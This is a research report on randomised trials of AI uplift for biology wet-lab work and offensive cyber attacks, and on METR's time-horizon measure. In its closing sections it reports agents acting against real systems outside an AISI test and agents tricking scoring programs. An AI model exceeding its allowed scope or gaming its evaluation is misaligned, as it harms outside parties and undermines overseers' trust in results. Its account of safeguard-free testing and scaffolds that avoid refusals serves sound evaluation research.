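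Forecasters made the same mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 of them to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 8% and 16%. The trial's most useful product may be the measured base rate it gives anyone planning a repeat.

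A standard formula gives the number of people, *n*, that a trial needs in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false positives to 5% in a two-sided test and 0.84 gives 80% power. The denominator is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

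Suppose AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%. The bracketed term is then 0.231 and the denominator is 0.0225, so each group needs about 81 people. If AI only doubles the rate, to 13.2%, each group needs about 317 people. The total of 634 is a little over four times the number in the 2025 trial. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per group | Cohorts of 153 |
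|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the planners expected | 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 | 0.9 |
| A 15-point rise | 6.6% | 21.6% | 81 | 1.1 |
| A doubling | 6.6% | 13.2% | 317 | 4.1 |
| The estimated 1.32-fold rise | 6.6% | 8.7% | about 2,500 | 32 |
| The observed gap in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 199 | 2.6 |

These estimates are approximate and somewhat higher than the paper's one-sided tests would require, but the differences between the rows are far larger than any error in the formula. Three cohorts could settle whether AI helps novices grow cells, but no plausible stall would last long enough to confirm a 1.32-fold improvement on the whole core sequence.

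This also explains how AI could help at almost every step without visibly affecting the final outcome. If three independent tasks each have a 40% chance of success, a person completes all three 6.4% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 45%, that rises to 9.1%, a 1.4-fold increase but a gain of less than three percentage points.

Researchers could detect an alarming result even if models kept changing. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By the formula, a trial could detect that gap in success rates with about 46 people per group. But the forecasters actually expected a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat, and distinguishing that from 6.6% would take more than 60,000 people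 per group. Extra cohorts are useful for effects between these extremes, such as a doubling of the success rate.

### Pooling several cohorts

If the model stays the same, every cohort measures the same effect, so researchers can combine the results. They would calculate the difference between the AI and control groups within each cohort, then average these differences, giving more weight to larger cohorts. Comparing people only with others in their own cohort keeps a stronger group of recruits or a bad batch of materials from distorting the result. If 6.6% of each group succeeds, one cohort can estimate the difference to within about 8 percentage points, and four cohorts can estimate it to within about 4.

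The average success rate is harder to interpret when each cohort uses a newer model. If four cohorts, each using the latest model, had success rates of 8%, 12%, 18% and 25%, the average would be just under 16%, which doesn't describe any of the four models and is well below the latest one's rate. METR published Righetti's proposal to run such trials about every six months, as a check on the benchmark tests that companies run at each release. That schedule would show a steep trend, but each point would have the statistical power of only one cohort.

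Researchers could pool cohorts without a stall if a company kept a snapshot of one model available, but the pooled result would describe a model several generations old. A stall would give them both a large sample and a current result, which is probably its main statistical benefit for this kind of research. The cohorts would still need the same tasks, scoring and scaffold, and later participants might be better at using AI than earlier ones.

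The researchers would also have to decide beforehand when to stop the trial. Testing for an effect at the 5% level after each of four cohorts raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 13%. Standard corrections can account for this, but they have to be in the plan before the first results arrive.

One long cohort during a stall could be more useful than several short ones. If the control group had succeeded at the 18.8% rate that the planners expected, detecting a doubling would take 86 people per group instead of 317. Novices might come closer to that rate with sixteen weeks instead of eight, which is partly why Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials. Keeping participants would be harder, though, since 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions in the eight-week trial.

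### Smaller trials and trials on paper

Before Active Site's trial, the main public attempt to measure uplift in a real laboratory was a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked employees with no laboratory background to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done alone.

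Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more from recording in detail where and why participants fail. Their pilot supports the second point. An earlier version of the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that success rates alone would not have revealed. But random assignment balances differences between people if the groups are large enough, and only a comparison of groups can show whether AI raised the success rate. Their proposal to let each participant attempt every stage, even after failing the one before, would help researchers both study failures and compare groups. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, so fewer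 of them provided data on the later task.

Novices do far better with AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

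The study had 57 participants in two very different cohorts. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked through questions for two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without it. The alternation was fixed, not random, and a few people found some of the questions online. These flaws seem too small to account for a fourfold difference.

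Both studies used models from the middle of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why the effect was so much larger in computer tasks. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a laboratory task also requires someone to carry out every step correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so even in computer tasks people didn't make full use of the models.

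Planning studies fall between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Amazon study in which people with a little relevant education wrote attack plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert would give, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. It distinguished between plans written with AI from the start and plans that people first wrote alone and then revised with AI, which laboratory trials have not yet done.

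Developers have run planning trials too, usually with very small groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers that had reported a human uplift trial by July 2025, and its groups had eight to ten people each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a later trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

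| Group | People or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group using Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only control group of six. No one produced a complete protocol, and the average number of errors was well above 1.8, the threshold below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. In a separate exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both substantially improved by AI and likely to work.

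The groups are too small for fine comparisons between models. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than people using the older Opus 4.5. This could be chance, or it could reflect different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours and the others had three. A planning trial this short can already fit between finishing a model and releasing it, so a stall would mainly let developers repeat it with larger groups under identical conditions. Repeating it would not show whether anyone could carry out the protocols in a laboratory, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard for an expert to execute.

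### Wrong advice from the models

Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. A reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND gives reason to doubt that a lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle, though many people read the Active Site result as evidence of such a barrier. If it were the main obstacle, better chatbots would change little, and a trial on 2025 models would stay informative for years.

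In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA task. Participants in that task first had to work out which of the supplied pieces fitted together and by what method. This part required no manual skill, so a good chatbot should have been able to do it.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, yet only 12 completed the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues then checked what each person had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied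 by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

The 41% may overestimate novices' manual skill, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more capable in general. Bad advice also doesn't fully explain why AI failed to help. The control group succeeded slightly more often at the same task. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so people without chatbots presumably made many mistakes too.

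Still, the recount suggests how large an effect better advice might have. If all 60 people had started with a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the DNA task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. A trial would need about 146 people per group to detect that difference, or almost exactly two cohorts. This scenario is generous, but it suggests that newer models could produce a gain large enough to detect by pooling cohorts.

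Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Other evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan complete DNA assembly experiments, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. Most failures came from missing a check that an experienced biologist would make routinely, and a novice would struggle to catch such an error.

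No research group appears to have published a wet-lab trial of 2026 models by early December 2026. The newest evidence comes from transcripts and benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November that test how well agents interpret experimental data, but it had no human participants in a laboratory. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial. Until someone does, the forecasters' prediction of 7% and the larger effect suggested by the reanalysis remain untested.

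### Novices or experts?

Some critics think that even a very large novice trial would measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask a chatbot and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time an untrained student can complete the core sequence with AI, people with some training may have been using the same models for years to get past their own obstacles. On this view, a company that waits for a positive novice trial before tightening its safeguards will act too late.

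The critics can also point to two past cases that don't fit the picture of a complete beginner with a chatbot. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. The likely sender of the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 was a senior biodefence researcher.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million, novice or expert, would try to cause mass death if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. To add the same expected number of successful attacks in both groups, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's. This is possible if novices gain almost nothing, but impossible if they gain even one percentage point. The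 calculation also leaves out people in between, such as those with an undergraduate degree and some laboratory experience, who are much more numerous than experts and much more capable than novices.

There is little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI help. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts probe Mythos Preview for dangerous uses, and several independently concluded that it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that it may seem that way because people miss errors outside their own field. The computer-based study found large gains for novices, but those gains mostly disappeared in the laboratory. A trial that gave novices, graduate students and experts the same tasks would answer the question directly, but there seems to be no public wet-lab trial of experts.

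Righetti defends the novice trial because it settled a factual dispute. In his post for METR, he says that researchers had disagreed sharply about what novices could do in a laboratory even without AI, and that a 15-point rise in a future trial will be easier to interpret now that a baseline exists. The forecasts support him. After forecasters learned the results, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Righetti also wants researchers to begin piloting expert studies immediately, so he and the critics disagree more about the value of the first trial than about what to do next. Novice trials seem worth repeating because they are feasible and have a baseline, but a negative result should not reassure anyone about trained people.

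### Expert studies during a stall

The easiest extension would be to repeat the Active Site tasks with graduate students, which Active Site lists as a possible next step. Universities have many graduate students, and their skills vary less than those of established researchers. The tasks would have to be made harder, because if most of the control group succeeded, there would be little room for AI to help. Designing and piloting harder tasks takes months, but if models stopped changing, the model used in the pilot would still be at the frontier when the trial began.

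For more senior people, a crossover design would make better use of a small sample. Each expert does one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, in random order. Researchers then compare each person with themselves, so it matters less that one participant has three years of experience and another has twenty. For an outcome such as time or a quality score, a crossover trial needs about (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. If *ρ* is 0.6, the crossover trial needs about a fifth as many people.

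Crossover trials are especially vulnerable to new releases. If a better model arrives between the two tasks, people who used AI on the first task will have had the old model and people who use it on the second will have the new one, so the effect of the release gets mixed up with the effect of the order. A stall would remove this problem, but people could still apply what they learned from AI on the first task to the second, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Longer gaps between tasks wouldn't help much, since people tend to remember techniques they have learned.

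Teams of experts working for months on something new are closest to the threat that worries many biosecurity researchers. Studies of these teams would gain the most from a stable model, but they would also be the hardest to run. A team trial compares teams rather than individuals, so detecting the 15-point rise in the earlier example would take 81 teams per group, or 648 experts in teams of four. Few institutions could recruit that many people away from their jobs, even if model progress paused. A realistic study would have perhaps ten teams and could detect only a very large effect, if any. The main reason to run it might then be the detailed observation that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend.

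Scoring would remain difficult too. The novice tasks had known correct results, but no one knows whether a new design works until someone builds and tests it, and doing that with a dangerous design would be indefensible. Researchers can ask experts to judge plans on paper, as Anthropic did, but experts may disagree or be wrong about what would work. Researchers can also use a harmless problem with a hidden answer. For the Mythos Preview system card, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a task in which people and models designed RNA sequences, and scored the designs against unpublished measurements. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the 57 human participants. A task like this can show whether AI improves the design of new sequences, but it covers only one step on the way to a weapon and takes people a few hours.

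Ethics committees would have good reason to move slowly. A novice who fails to grow cells learns little that is dangerous, but a study that makes experts better at novel biological design may leave them with knowledge that nobody can take back. The organisers would need harmless substitutes for every hazardous step, vetted participants, and reviewers able to recognise a dangerous result before it was published. An agreed pause of known length would give them time to arrange this without worrying that the model would become obsolete.

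## What could cyber misuse trials establish?

Cyber trials avoid many of the practical problems of laboratory work. Participants need only a computer, researchers can wipe and reuse a practice network, and software can record every step. But the task involves no physical work, so an AI agent may be able to do all of it. For this reason, a large RAND trial was out of date before it was published, and a pause in model progress would only partly have prevented this.

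### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds. The AI tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

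Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text as proof. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish.

AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. A trial would need about 96 people per group to detect an 18-point rise from an illustrative starting rate of 20%, but RAND had fewer than 80 in each half before dividing them by skill. There is even weaker evidence that novices gain more, because that comparison depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers.

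Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally at every step. If they are right, AI may do more to increase the number of people who get started than to help them through the hardest part. A later trial could test this by removing the AI after the opening stage and checking whether novices keep their lead, as they should if they had learned something.

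Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI were less skilled on average, and the true gain in speed was larger.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, points the same way. It gave 38 novices eight tasks and recorded 101 attempts. Novices with code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate result, found no significant effect. Weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones, although some of that could be chance, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time.

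### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the original trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers' instructions to Claude Code contained no real cyber knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process froze.

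One agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target system. At least one of the times therefore looks better than it should, but this hardly changes the contrast with a trial in which almost nobody finished the harder chains. Evaluators should rebuild the target before each run so that no progress carries over.

The retest reflects AI as of April 2026, the month before RAND published the human trial. RAND published less than five months after the last sessions, which was not especially slow, since Active Site took almost six.

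The retest used a newer model and also replaced the chatbot with an agent. Someone using a chatbot has to understand the advice, carry it out, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the output and tries again, so the person supervises the work instead of doing it. The switch to an agent therefore removed most of the steps at which a novice can fail.

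### Was it the model or the scaffold?

The two RAND studies cover two of the four possible combinations.

| | Person using a chatbot | Agent doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not covered |
| 2026 models | Not covered | Agents solved every challenge |

Running the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges would show how much the scaffold contributed. This might cost no more than the retest did, and companies would only need to keep the old snapshots available. Testing how people perform with 2026 chatbots would require another human trial.

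The best substitute comes from a 24-hour student competition with 17 newly written challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant. They separately ran four agent scaffolds on three of the assistant's models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which RAND had also used. The table shows how many challenges each combination of scaffold and model solved.

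| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Opus 4.1 solved between 2 and 10 challenges, depending on the scaffold. The weakest model solved no more than 3 with any scaffold. A better scaffold can therefore change a result greatly, but only if the model is good enough to use it.

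The strongest combination would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours at a cost of less than $100. Tang and colleagues found that the students' vague requests and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The comparison between agents and people was not randomised, and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The differences between scaffolds are more reliable, because every agent faced the same challenges under the same rules.

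Scaffolds also mattered on a real network. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The researchers scored the findings by difficulty and severity. GPT-5, which was also in the RAND trial, outscored five of the ten professionals in the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS. It outscored two in OpenAI's Codex and none in a simpler scaffold.

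On a standard set of short challenges, however, GPT-5 scored about the same in ARTEMIS and the simpler scaffold (48.6% and 45.9%). Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS improves planning over long tasks without adding security knowledge. Tang's weaker scaffolds had a more basic fault: their tools could not handle some interactions the challenges required.

The consulting firm Booz Allen reports a still larger effect in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It had 18 models try to break into a test network without any scaffold, and Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80 points out of 100. The firm then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack scaffold and says the combination rivalled Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, identifies the Sonnet model as the one that had placed 15th, with 13 points. This is weaker evidence than the two academic studies, because Booz Allen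 gives no score for the combination and sells cyber services to governments.

Better scaffolds don't explain everything, because a stronger model also made a difference on long attacks. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had also run older models on it as agents, and none had completed it. They included Sonnet 3.7 from the RAND trial and Opus 4.6, which solved all of RAND's challenges.

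If the frontier had stopped in August 2025, the RAND trial would still have been current when it came out, as a measure of people using the best chatbots. But it would have been a poor guide to what a novice could do with the best available tools, because Claude Code and Codex could already run 2025 models as agents. Those models in a good scaffold would probably have solved some of the harder challenges, though perhaps not all.

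The gap would also have widened during the stall. AISI found that models got further on "The Last Ones" when it let them process more text, up to the largest amount it tried. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that only eight hours' worth of computing on one high-end chip significantly improved an agent's hacking performance. Anyone planning a trial for a stall should therefore run the best available agent on the tasks at the start and again just before publication.

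Updates to a model can matter as much as launches. In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower", a cyber range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An agreed pause that stopped launches but allowed updates like this one would not keep the frontier stable.

### What a person adds to an agent

The RAND trial tested how much AI helps a person. Once an agent can finish the task alone, the answer is uninteresting, because anyone who can start the agent gets the same result. A more useful trial would then test how much a person adds to the agent, and whether an expert adds more than a novice.

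By December 2026, agents working alone had gone well beyond RAND's challenges. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

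Novices have also begun to rely on AI agents outside the laboratory. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who broke into 14 companies by giving agents vague instructions.

There is little evidence yet on what people add to an agent's performance. After the student competition, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the commercial agent to return to the five challenges it had failed and give it occasional help. With that help, the agent solved two more, enough to move it from second place to first. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and a person with relevant experience told it to stop and examine the program another way. But the developers had built the agent and knew which challenges it had failed. A novice might not have helped, or might have steered the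 agent away from a good idea.

A trial could measure this by comparing three conditions on the same networks: an agent alone, an agent with a novice, and an agent with an expert. If the agent alone did as well as the agent with an expert, the shortage of skilled hackers would no longer limit attacks of that kind. If experts still added a lot, researchers could use the records to identify the steps where they intervened. Those steps are the bottlenecks that Aguirre and colleagues want future studies to focus on, because a small improvement there could produce many more successful attacks. The networks would have to be hard enough that the agent alone fails fairly often, which rules out RAND's challenges.

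A much larger dataset can't answer the question. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 competition. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved one or more. Hack The Box attributes the difference to AI but describes no random assignment. Entrants with a working AI agent are likely to be more skilled or more motivated than average, and they might have done better even without it.

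The company also found that the AI teams' advantage was 3.2-fold overall but only 1.7-fold among the top 5% of teams, a group that included only about six AI teams. The smaller advantage could mean that experts gain less from AI, or that the best human-only teams were as skilled as the people who chose to bring agents.

### Refusals

Half of RAND's participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made people less efficient, but refusals were not randomly assigned. Participants who got further may have asked for more dangerous things and been refused more often, so comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not show how much the safeguards reduced uplift.

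Other studies found very different refusal rates. Che and colleagues saw few refusals from ten models. Some of the students in Tang's competition named refusals as their biggest frustration with AI, but agents running the same models did not have this problem. Lin and colleagues found that two scaffolds refused their task outright, while ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same underlying models. When Booz Allen gave two OpenAI models an identical task, the general-purpose model refused and the version tuned for security work complied. Refusal rates evidently depend on the task, the wording and the scaffold, so a rate from a chatbot trial is weak evidence of how often agents will refuse.

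Researchers could measure the effect of safeguards by randomly assigning people to no AI, a model with its usual safeguards, or the same model without them. The difference in results between the last two groups would show how much the safeguards protect. Active Site tested only models without their biology filters, and RAND's participants met refusals throughout, so neither trial allowed this comparison. Researchers would need a developer willing to supply both versions and keep them unchanged.

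Even during a stall, the answer would lose relevance as open-weight models caught up. AISI estimated in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and later found a smaller gap, so they could catch up within a year.

### Trials with live defenders

Most of these tests used passive targets, with nobody to notice the intrusion, block an account or repair a weakness during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations must include active defenders, although such evaluations are harder to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

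Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tried this with AI on both sides. An attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals on undefended networks, and between 0% and 55% when defending agents were present. In a military scenario, the defenders reduced the number of machines it took over from 16 to zero. On a simulated company network, the best defender slowed the attack threefold and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model defending the same network detected the attacker ten times sooner but locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

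Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model. They argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because attackers and defenders will both get better. That holds only if the two sides improve at similar rates. Booz Allen expects attackers to gain an advantage in the near term because companies have old systems and slow procedures. It expects defenders to start regaining the advantage within one to two years.

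AISI's experience with its own cloud systems supports the idea that defenders face delays that attackers don't. Defenders have to check every report a model produces, even though one correct report is enough for an attacker. A model found a serious attack route through AISI's systems for under £150, but AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate important reports from noise, and the method took more staff time than any other it tried.

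A defending agent could stop every attack by switching everything off, so a fair test must also score whether ordinary users can still do their jobs. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time under such a rule. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an earlier study of attack-and-defence contests found no statistically significant difference between how well agents attacked and how well they defended, though the systems were much simpler than a company network.

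Few trials have measured how much AI helps human defenders. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a crossover design like the one suggested for biology experts. Each participant has 30 minutes to repair each of four pieces of vulnerable software, two with AI and two without. The design tests repair but not noticing or containing an attack in progress.

The trial most worth months of work would compare four groups, in which AI is given to neither side, only the attackers, only the defenders, or both. As an invented example, if attackers succeed 20% of the time when nobody has AI, 80% when only they have it, and 30% when both sides do, a trial like RAND's would measure a 60-point increase, but giving AI to both sides would raise attackers' success by only 10 points. In reality, giving it to both sides could lower their success.

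Attacks by agents are cheap to repeat. The fastest run on Zero Energy cost $50, and at that price 200 runs would cost $10,000. Testing human defenders is slower. A team that has defended a network once knows its weak points, so each new exercise needs a different network or a different team. If ten teams of five each took part in all four conditions, with a day for each exercise, the trial would take 200 person-days of skilled work, plus the months needed to build the networks. A stall would help because the first and last teams would face the same attacker.

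Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits make the tests safer but less like a real attack.

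### Attempts and damage

The expected damage from cyber attacks is roughly

*damage* = *A* × *p* × *h*,

where *A* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. Trials can estimate how AI changes *p* for people of different skill against a particular network. They reveal little about *A*, because everyone in a trial has already agreed to attack. Whether people attack real targets depends on money, motive and the risk of arrest. Onboarding uplift suggests that AI could raise *A* by encouraging beginners, but a volunteer who keeps going on a practice system may not be willing to commit a crime.

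If defenders adapt, damage can fall even when a trial finds that AI helps attackers. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles *p* from 10% to 20%, and the number of attempts triples. If harm per success stays the same, damage rises sixfold. If defenders then repair enough weaknesses to bring *p* down to 2%, damage falls to 40% below its original level.

Researchers could study part of this adaptation during a stall by keeping two copies of each practice network, one unchanged and one that defenders updated with new tools and repairs as they became available. They could then attack both copies with the same agent every few months to measure how much the defenders' work had reduced *p*, without a new model confusing the comparison. To estimate damage from this, they would still need to know how many real organisations keep their systems as well maintained as the updated copy.

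## Could studies of agents on very long tasks catch up during a stall?

The fastest agent to break into AISI's hardest cyber range needed a little over five hours. It is much harder to find out whether agents can do projects that would take a skilled person a month, because someone has to work on such a project for a month. METR's time horizon is the main attempt to measure agents by how long tasks take people, and in 2026 models became too capable for its tasks almost as fast as METR could add longer ones. A stall would let the human part of this work catch up. It would matter less for studies in which researchers leave agents running for weeks and record what goes wrong.

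### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR starts with tasks that software can score. The collection it used for the first part of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People and agents get the same instructions, and the same program scores their work.

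METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, successful times of 4 and 9 hours give 6 hours instead of 6.5. Fithian and Nguyen report that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR relied on an expert's figure for those. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

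Next, METR uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for the model, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process takes at least one or two weeks. Equipment and tasks break, and several people check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

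*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). With *h* at 12 hours and an illustrative *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

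The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks that take people similar amounts of time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

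### Why the estimate breaks down for the best models

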